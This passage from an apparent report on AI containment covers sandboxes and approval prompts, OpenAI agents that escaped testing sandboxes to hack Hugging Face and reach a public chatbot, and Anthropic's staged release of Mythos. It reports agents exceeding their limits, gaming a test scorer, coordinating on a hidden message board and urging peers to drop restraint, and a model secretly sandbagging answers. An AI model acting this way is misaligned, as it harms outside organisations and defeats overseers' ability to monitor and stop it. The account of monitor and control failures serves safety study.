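The sandbox also can't make the fix itself safe. Once the engineer puts the new code on the live website, it runs outside the sandbox, on a system that holds real customers' records. As with the oracle's answers, somebody has to judge the code first, and the sandbox's limits ensure only that it goes to the engineer before it reaches customers.

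### Who sets the limits

The developer of a coding agent chooses its default limits. On a user's own computer, Codex has no network access by default and can write only to the current project and temporary folders. It can't alter the project's stored history without permission.

A company that buys the agent can set stricter rules for its staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its own employees. Administrators make the sandbox mandatory, allow some websites, block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees can't override these rules.

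Where no administrator has done this, the individual user decides. A Codex user can turn off both the sandbox and the approvals with one option, which has "dangerously" in its name. Users of OpenClaw and similar assistants have to do more of the work themselves. Pirch and colleagues found that running one securely took detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

It is harder to tell who sets the limits on agents that work inside the AI companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combines developers' published frameworks, reports and legal duties into a picture of a typical company. These documents describe sandboxes and lists of permitted commands in some detail, but don't identify who writes the rules these enforce. They identify someone who can widen a model's deployment, but nobody whose job is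 to narrow it. Such people may exist without appearing in public documents. If they don't exist, a company could approve many small exceptions, each reasonable, without anyone checking their combined effect.

Only 26 of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey ran their agents in a sandbox, and 35 had never tried one. The survey was informal and drew on Prasakis's own contacts, a third of whom worked in security, so the share among programmers in general may well be lower. Most of those who didn't use a sandbox had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. To make it easier to use, Prasakis's own sandbox relaxes the usual rule of blocking everything by default. For example, it automatically gives the agent access to the folder the user is working in, and the agent can edit or delete anything there.

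Approval prompts also become less effective with use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which one prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

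In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, a second AI system reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This classifier stopped 89% of the commands in the experiment. The testers worked in a practice environment, and people might take more care with their own files, but the gap is large enough that the classifier is probably safer than a tired user.

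The classifier is still a weaker limit than a sandbox. It has to classify each command correctly, and it missed 11% of the dangerous ones, whereas a machine with no route to the customer database blocks every attempt to reach it. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

A sandbox can also reduce the number of permission prompts, since an agent doesn't need permission for actions that stay inside it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these prompts by 84%. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sandbox needs upkeep, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Auto mode spares users that work, which probably helps explain why Anthropic made it the default and left the sandbox optional.

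## OpenAI agents that left their sandboxes in 2026

OpenAI runs its unfinished models in sandboxes, but in 2026 agents repeatedly got out of them. The company has published dated accounts of two cases. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. In September, a month after OpenAI had announced stronger defences, a model in training reached a chatbot on the public internet.

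### The attack on Hugging Face

The first signs came two months before the attack. In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had cut off many of the agents in these runs from the internet and from each other. Their only remaining connection was to an internal store that supplied software packages. On May 12 an agent left a note in the store asking the others for a missing file. Agents gradually came to use the store as a message board, and by May 26 one had reached the internet through it.

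An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later had to respond didn't know the message board existed. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store out of service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests.

The test that led to the attack, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a secret code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, using several models. Agents running an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, carried out most of what followed. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller part.

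| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| July 9 | An agent takes over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and gains a base for later attacks |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online, and shares them |
| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join in |
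| July 12 | The agents gain administrator-level control over several groups of servers |
| July 13 | Message-board traffic falls, and some agents turn back to OpenAI's own network |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity, and staff begin stopping the tests |
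| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

The July 17 entry comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Days after the attack peaked, OpenAI still thought it might be a victim. Hugging Face had already detected the intruders and stopped them on its own servers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that thousands of agents got out of the sandbox.

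The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. By July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the July events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

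### Why the agents kept going

The agents' written reasoning contains little about freedom. They broke out to get a better score, like the hypothetical Super Mario player that Babcock and colleagues described in 2016.

There were 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper online and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they obtained each code.

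OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check the agents were guarding against, so the attack gained them no points.

For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, but some agents still showed restraint. A few read the message board, described the activity as unethical and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its instructions covered only the test. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

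Yudkowsky's box games tested whether an AI could persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. In July, agents persuaded other agents to abandon their restraints, and no person was following the conversation. A limit that depends on each agent's judgement is weaker when agents can pressure each other, and OpenAI had relied on keeping them apart.

Scientific American quoted an expert who objected to calling the agent rogue, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." That fairly describes the motive, since the agents were still working on the test. But OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack another company, and several wrote that doing so was outside the task.

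### The first pause

OpenAI deactivated the research model and encrypted its weights. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it restart. Beginning in late July, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The restrictions also delayed GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the attack.

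On August 18 OpenAI said it had removed shared services that an agent might exploit and had begun separating risky work so that one break-in wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in many training runs, but it hadn't switched the monitors on for the July tests. It now required them for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitors used about a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitored.

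OpenAI also made a rule that staff have 30 minutes after a top-priority alert to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI also began rewarding models for reporting that a task was broken or impossible, or for stopping safely, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, when it restarted under the new requirements.

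### The September 20 run

Just over three weeks later, OpenAI gave a model in training biographical details and clues from a public blog post and asked it to identify the author. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reconstructs the run from OpenAI's incident report. The model's search tool kept returning irrelevant material. The model tried the big search engines directly, but the sandbox blocked them. It then found that a basic network service was still open and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

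The model's first attempts failed. Then it asked the chatbot for the capital of France and got the right answer. It sent 18 more questions by the same route. In 14 it passed on clues about the author, and in the other four it asked for help running web searches, loading pages or leaving the sandbox by a different route. Most of the chatbot's answers were of little use, and the model eventually reported that it had failed to identify the author.

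OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The run should have stopped automatically at that point, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after the alert, which is five times as long as the August rule allows for the most serious alerts.

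Before a run like this, OpenAI writes a safety case, an argument that the work can go ahead safely. This one assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and the second was only partly right. The monitor caught this run, but OpenAI's review found other requests whose seriousness the monitor had underrated. It sometimes classified requests as failing to get online when they had only failed to get useful information. A separate detector watched for the kind of suspicious traffic the model used, but it was configured to ignore this sandbox.

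The training was also meant to discourage such behaviour. Zinner notes that OpenAI's reward system already correctly penalised the escape, yet the model escaped anyway.

This incident was far less serious than the one in July, since the model had only sent some questions to a chatbot. Kahn takes it as a sign that the August improvements were insufficient, which seems right for the network barrier and the automatic stop. But detection had greatly improved. OpenAI's alert took minutes, whereas in July it came nearly a week after the attack on Hugging Face had peaked.

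### The second pause

OpenAI then stopped all tool use by its most capable models, including in training and testing. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers look for ways around the safeguards. It put two independent barriers across the route the model had used and began adding and testing new alerts. It also decided not to resume training that model.

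OpenAI was vaguer about the failed shutdown. As Zinner points out, the company wrote in its report only that it was "addressing these operational gaps". This matters because the automatic stop is meant to work when the barriers fail.

Work resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. On October 23 OpenAI announced that it had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training. Earlier in the year it had disabled that access only for some tasks. The ban is simpler to enforce than a set of permitted connections, but presumably makes it harder to train agents to work on the live web, as many customers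 want.

### Other victims and other developers

Hugging Face was one of many organisations affected. Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more incidents since July, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some of the incidents, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users onto the internet. Fortune put the number of images at 53.

Outsiders found several of the incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. Earlier in the year, a group of its agents took over a German wiki site, and Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework, on September 17.

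A week later the research firm Transluce reported further attacks that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, lists Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico among the targets. Transluce also found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, the same weekend as the chatbot incident.

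By September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to find the full extent of the problem. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it had found.

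Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Similar incidents occurred when outside testers ran OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes one case at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given agents internet access to make its test realistic. In another, the security firm Irregular had meant to isolate the agents but had set up the test environment incorrectly. These cases suggest that the difficulty lies partly in hacking tests themselves, because a tester has to let a model attack something and rely on barriers to keep it to the right target.

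Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Some of these may turn out to be harmless, and the figure is not a count of sandbox escapes or of attacks like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI's review, for example, includes cases in which it had allowed a model to go online and the model then used that access in unintended ways. The figure also does not give the number of victims, because one organisation can appear in many incidents.

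### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July attack. It bases this on later tests. When it gave the models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the test's infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

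In another experiment, OpenAI set the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and planted decoy targets in the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests.

Critics reply that the fault lies in the model, and that adding safeguards around it doesn't fix this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument in July, before OpenAI revealed its part in the attack. His example was an OpenAI model that had found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. Results for the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to go on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the model got around its sandbox and posted them there. Mowshowitz thought the model had learned to be persistent and had applied this to getting past the limits of its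 sandbox as well as to its task.

OpenAI's claim is plausible as it applies to customers. It is less reassuring about testing, because OpenAI had deliberately left those safeguards off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The estimate about monitoring also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

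An early alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The tests continued after a team saw agents using the message board in late May. In September the alert came promptly, but the run went on for hours.

### Who judged the repair

Nobody at OpenAI decided to let these agents loose. The research model behind the July attack was never going to become a product, so it would not have reached a release decision, which is when many of the checks in OpenAI's framework apply. OpenAI did decide to test a model capable of hacking with its refusals reduced, give it a very large reasoning budget and leave the package store within its reach. Any developer makes choices like these during testing, generally without outside approval.

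OpenAI itself decided when to pause, set the conditions for restarting and determined that it had met them. A committee of its board oversaw the July review, and the security company CrowdStrike advised on it.

The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues was narrower. It mostly covered one week of the agents' behaviour and excluded OpenAI's plans for preventing another escape, so it couldn't establish whether the August changes would work. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed in it any removal that was important to their conclusions.

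Zinner contrasts two views on the burden of proof in AI safety. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, regards containment failures as engineering problems that AI companies can find and fix. He wants them to spend far more on testing, and wouldn't be surprised if developing a model then took ten times as much computing power. Nvidia would sell much of that computing power, though this doesn't make him wrong about the testing. The journalist Ezra Klein argues that companies should have to show that self-improving AI is safe before they pursue it.

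Huang also welcomes outside auditors, so having them review the evidence before a company restarted could reconcile the two views. They would need proof that the old gap was closed and a live test showing that the shutdown mechanism works. A bill introduced in Congress in July would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to shut down, but OpenAI's two pauses also raised the question of who should approve the restart.

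## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld in April 2026 and followed by a public version in June

The research model that attacked Hugging Face never required a release decision, but Anthropic had to make one in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. The company withheld the model from the public because of its hacking skills, then began selling a model of the same class to the public nine weeks later. OpenAI made a similar reversal in 2019 with a much weaker model. Two of the people who announced that model, Dario and Daniela Amodei, now run Anthropic.

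### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more, and on familiar topics about half of its attempts made reasonable sense. The full model had 1.5 billion learned numbers, called parameters or weights. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version 8% of that size and withheld the full model.

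In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text, such as fake news, spam and messages impersonating real people. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped the delay would give them time to discuss what they should publish.

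In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release. It published a version about a quarter of the full size that month, a half-size version in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, selected research groups studied the larger versions.

Critics called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as a student at Brown University, argued that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Others thought the approach might be useful for later models even if it did little for GPT-2. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research,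 and that OpenAI was creating one.

The critics were right that others could copy the model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, after a person had selected the better samples, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. They also found the full model barely more convincing than the half-sized one, with credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Another partner showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

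In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay probably did little to prevent misuse, since several other groups already had their own versions of GPT-2. More likely, OpenAI had overestimated how much people would want to misuse the model. The staged release ended with OpenAI publishing the weights, which can't be reversed. Anthropic has not published the weights of any Mythos model.

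### The decision of April 7

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. Signs during training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had not done this with any earlier model.

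In tests, the model found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These were "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers don't yet know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 flaws. Mythos Preview scored 69% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model in early June, scored 40%.

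Anthropic later found that a Mythos model needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios. Speed also matters because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw is, and many owners take days or weeks to install the fix.

Anthropic reasoned that the same skills would help both people who repair software and people who attack it. If everyone got the model at once, attackers could start immediately, while defenders would still have to check and distribute every repair. So the company gave the model to defenders first. Nolan (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Anthropic was worried about large-scale AI-driven attacks that year.

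Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by almost every measure it had, and the model's conduct was not the main reason for withholding it. Anthropic did add that rare lapses by a model so skilled at hacking could be very concerning. A footnote to the system card says that Anthropic's safety framework did not require the decision. The card assesses four dangers under that framework: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that work against their owners, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in all four, and thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Hacking is not among the four, whereas OpenAI's framework has thresholds for it. Anthropic therefore had no published threshold to apply and withheld the model on its own judgement.

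The company was also less sure of its assessment than it had been with earlier models. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many tests with clear answers, so the assessors relied more on trends and on the impressions of staff who had used it. Late in the process, they also found mistakes that could have led them to underestimate the model.

### Who assesses and who signs

Specialists in each field run the tests and write up their findings, and other staff comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety framework, then makes the final decision on how the new model changes Anthropic's published risk assessment. Government bodies and other outside groups also tested Mythos Preview. They had no vote, but Anthropic took their results into account.

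That determination is about risk and doesn't settle who gets the model. In its account of the access decision, Anthropic writes "we decided" without naming a person or committee, and it doesn't mention its board of directors or its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Trust is the more unusual of the two bodies. It has no stake in the company's profits, and it exists to keep Anthropic to its mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, lists the Trust's members in October as the global health specialist Neil Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. The members choose their own successors.

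The Trust's main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. If it strongly opposed a release, it could elect directors who agreed, and they could overrule or replace the chief executive. This would take time, though, and a release takes only a day. The Trust's directors also don't always hold a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. If the board had split along those lines over a model, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have decided, because he breaks ties.

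Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The trust agreement is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it can stop the release of a model.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and the new structure gives the founders more formal power than they had when they withheld Mythos Preview. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can also elect three directors. For one of the Trust's four seats, a board committee can reject the Trust's choice of director, or its removal of a director without cause, and put the matter to a vote of the employees. Ordinary shareholders have little say. Anthropic's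 legal status as a public benefit company also protects directors from lawsuits by investors who wanted a more profitable decision about safety.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put growing pressure on these arrangements. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board used its formal power in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were on their way out. Anthropic's Trust has never had to find out whether the staff would back it against the founders, and the employee vote would give them an official way to say.

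### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its vetted-access programme Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the networking and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic included Google, a direct competitor in AI, because so many people and organisations depend on its software.

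The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's general rules on prohibited uses still applied. Partners used the model through Anthropic or one of three large cloud services, so they did not have the weights. Anthropic also kept filters on the model that blocked help with biological weapons, and controlled who could get an exemption.

The model was expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gives a price of $25 per million tokens (pieces of text usually shorter than a word) sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. To offset this, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It also promised $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security.

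By the start of June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

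Confirming flaws, reporting them, writing repairs and getting users to install them now took longer than finding the flaws. Anthropic began shifting its help towards this work, and many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write repairs. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to eventually need tools this strong, far more than it could vet individually.

### Uninvited users

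On April 21 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that job helped the group get in. The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, which supplies AI training data.

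There is good evidence that a group gained access to the model. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The group had apparently not used the model for hacking, but it still had access two weeks after the announcement, and the public learned of the access from a news organisation.

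David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it "was bound to happen", because thousands of people inside the fifty organisations probably had access. Lindner seems right about the risk of giving so many people access, and that risk is greater in the programme of about 200 organisations that followed. Lindner also said that China must already have the model, but there is no evidence for this beyond the argument that if a chat group could get in, a government could. The chat group only used the model and didn't take the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

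### The split of June 9

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards on hacking lifted, as an upgrade.

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests before the model answers. They cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

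The biology filter is much broader than those on earlier models, which blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic then found that its Mythos-class models could predict, better than specialised software, how genetic changes would affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Someone could misuse the same skill to design a dangerous virus, so at launch Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions, including innocent ones, to Opus.

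Anthropic then had people try to break the safeguards, above all by finding a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester sent harmful hacking requests one at a time, with and without 30 published tricks, and Fable complied with none. The UK's AI Security Institute tested only briefly but made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

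These results are encouraging for a first line of defence, but the Institute's result is worrying because a criminal group would have much more time. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks altogether. It wants to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them. It needs records to do that, so it introduced its 30-day retention of customers' data with this launch, including for businesses.

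When users asked Fable for help building advanced AI, such as designing the systems that train large models, it also gave deliberately weaker answers without telling them. The system card disclosed this, and developers were furious. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball calling it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed the rule. Fable still limits its help with these requests, but it now tells the user when it refuses one or passes it to a weaker model. The article objects that Anthropic was stopping customers from building products that might compete with its own. That is a fair complaint, because Anthropic also profits from the safeguard.

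Both models were available for only three days before a US government export order led Anthropic to suspend them.

### What changed in nine weeks

Mythos 5 was no less dangerous than the model Anthropic had withheld, and it scored 78% on ExploitBench, nine points higher. The case for a public release therefore rested almost entirely on the safeguards.

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that it, and as far as it knew every other developer, had "yet to develop". One week later, it described its safeguards as robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months and can't have invented them in that week.

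Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic settled for less precise safeguards than it had wanted. In its June 2 statement, it wanted safeguards strong enough to stop an attacker and precise enough to let a security engineer keep working. The ones it released were strong but imprecise. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to block some legitimate work. Anthropic says it accepted overly broad filters because it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could. It could do so because Opus 4.8 was a decent substitute, so a biologist whose question set off the filter still got an answer, though a weaker one.

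Defenders also had some time with a Mythos model before anything similar went on public sale. The first partners had nine weeks, but the 150 organisations that joined in June, including the water and power companies, had about one week. After that, defenders' head start depended on Fable's filters working.

Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly with no safeguards. If that was right, withholding Mythos would have gained only limited time. The same forecast gave Anthropic a commercial reason to start selling first, and nobody outside the company can tell how much weight it gave each consideration.

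### Access by November

Anthropic has kept the June arrangement but loosened its terms. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, again describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Individuals on paid plans can use Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is limited to organisations that apply and pass a check, through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

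Anthropic has also narrowed the filters. It reduced the number of harmless biology questions that Fable 5 refused. Since releasing Fable 5.1 in September, it has let any user search source code for flaws, while still blocking riskier requests. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because the model could both find flaws and write attacks that exploit them. Writing such attacks is still restricted.

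The 30-day rule now has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some vetted security customers can keep using the model with no retention until the company finishes a system to monitor requests stored on the customer's own computers. These customers have the fewest filters, so Anthropic is relying heavily on its check of who they are.

Anthropic's ordinary models have been catching up. On one of the company's hacking tests, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now has to restrict this kind of hacking ability in its standard product, and security teams can apply for looser limits there too.

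### Prudence, publicity or a shortage of computers

Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". He runs OpenAI, a competitor, and ran it when it released GPT-2 in stages, but his suspicion isn't absurd. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises its power, and Anthropic was seven months away from selling shares. Anthropic had more concrete evidence of danger, however, than OpenAI had in 2019, when it withheld GPT-2 for fear of what people might do with it. Anthropic could point to specific faults in software that millions of people use, and Mozilla, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults in its own browser, repaired 271 of them. The desire for publicity may well have shaped how Anthropic announced its decision, but Anthropic didn't make up the danger.

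A shortage of computing capacity is harder to rule out. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.8, which suggests that it was expensive to run. In June Anthropic openly rationed Fable 5 because capacity was short. Subscribers could use it at no extra charge for two weeks, then would have to pay for each use until there was enough capacity. A company short of capacity might welcome an excuse to limit a model to 50 customers. But if capacity had been the only problem in April, Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone willing to pay the high price. It would not have needed to restrict partners to security work or give away up to $100 million of computing time.

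Prudence explains those two choices better than the alternatives do. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, reached the same view on the first day, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Capacity and price probably affected the timing of the public version, since by June Anthropic had a stronger model that cost customers less than half as much. The 10,000 flaws the partners had found don't show how much good the delay did, because finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's owner has installed the repair.

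## GPT-6 Astra, released after its maker rated it a critical hacking risk

Anthropic had no published threshold for hacking risk when it withheld Mythos Preview. OpenAI had one, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company judged to have crossed it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning and two days after confirming the critical rating.

The warning came on August 7, 2026. Tests over the previous few days had shown a large advance in hacking, and the night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes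 a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the government about the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking skills.

### The Critical threshold

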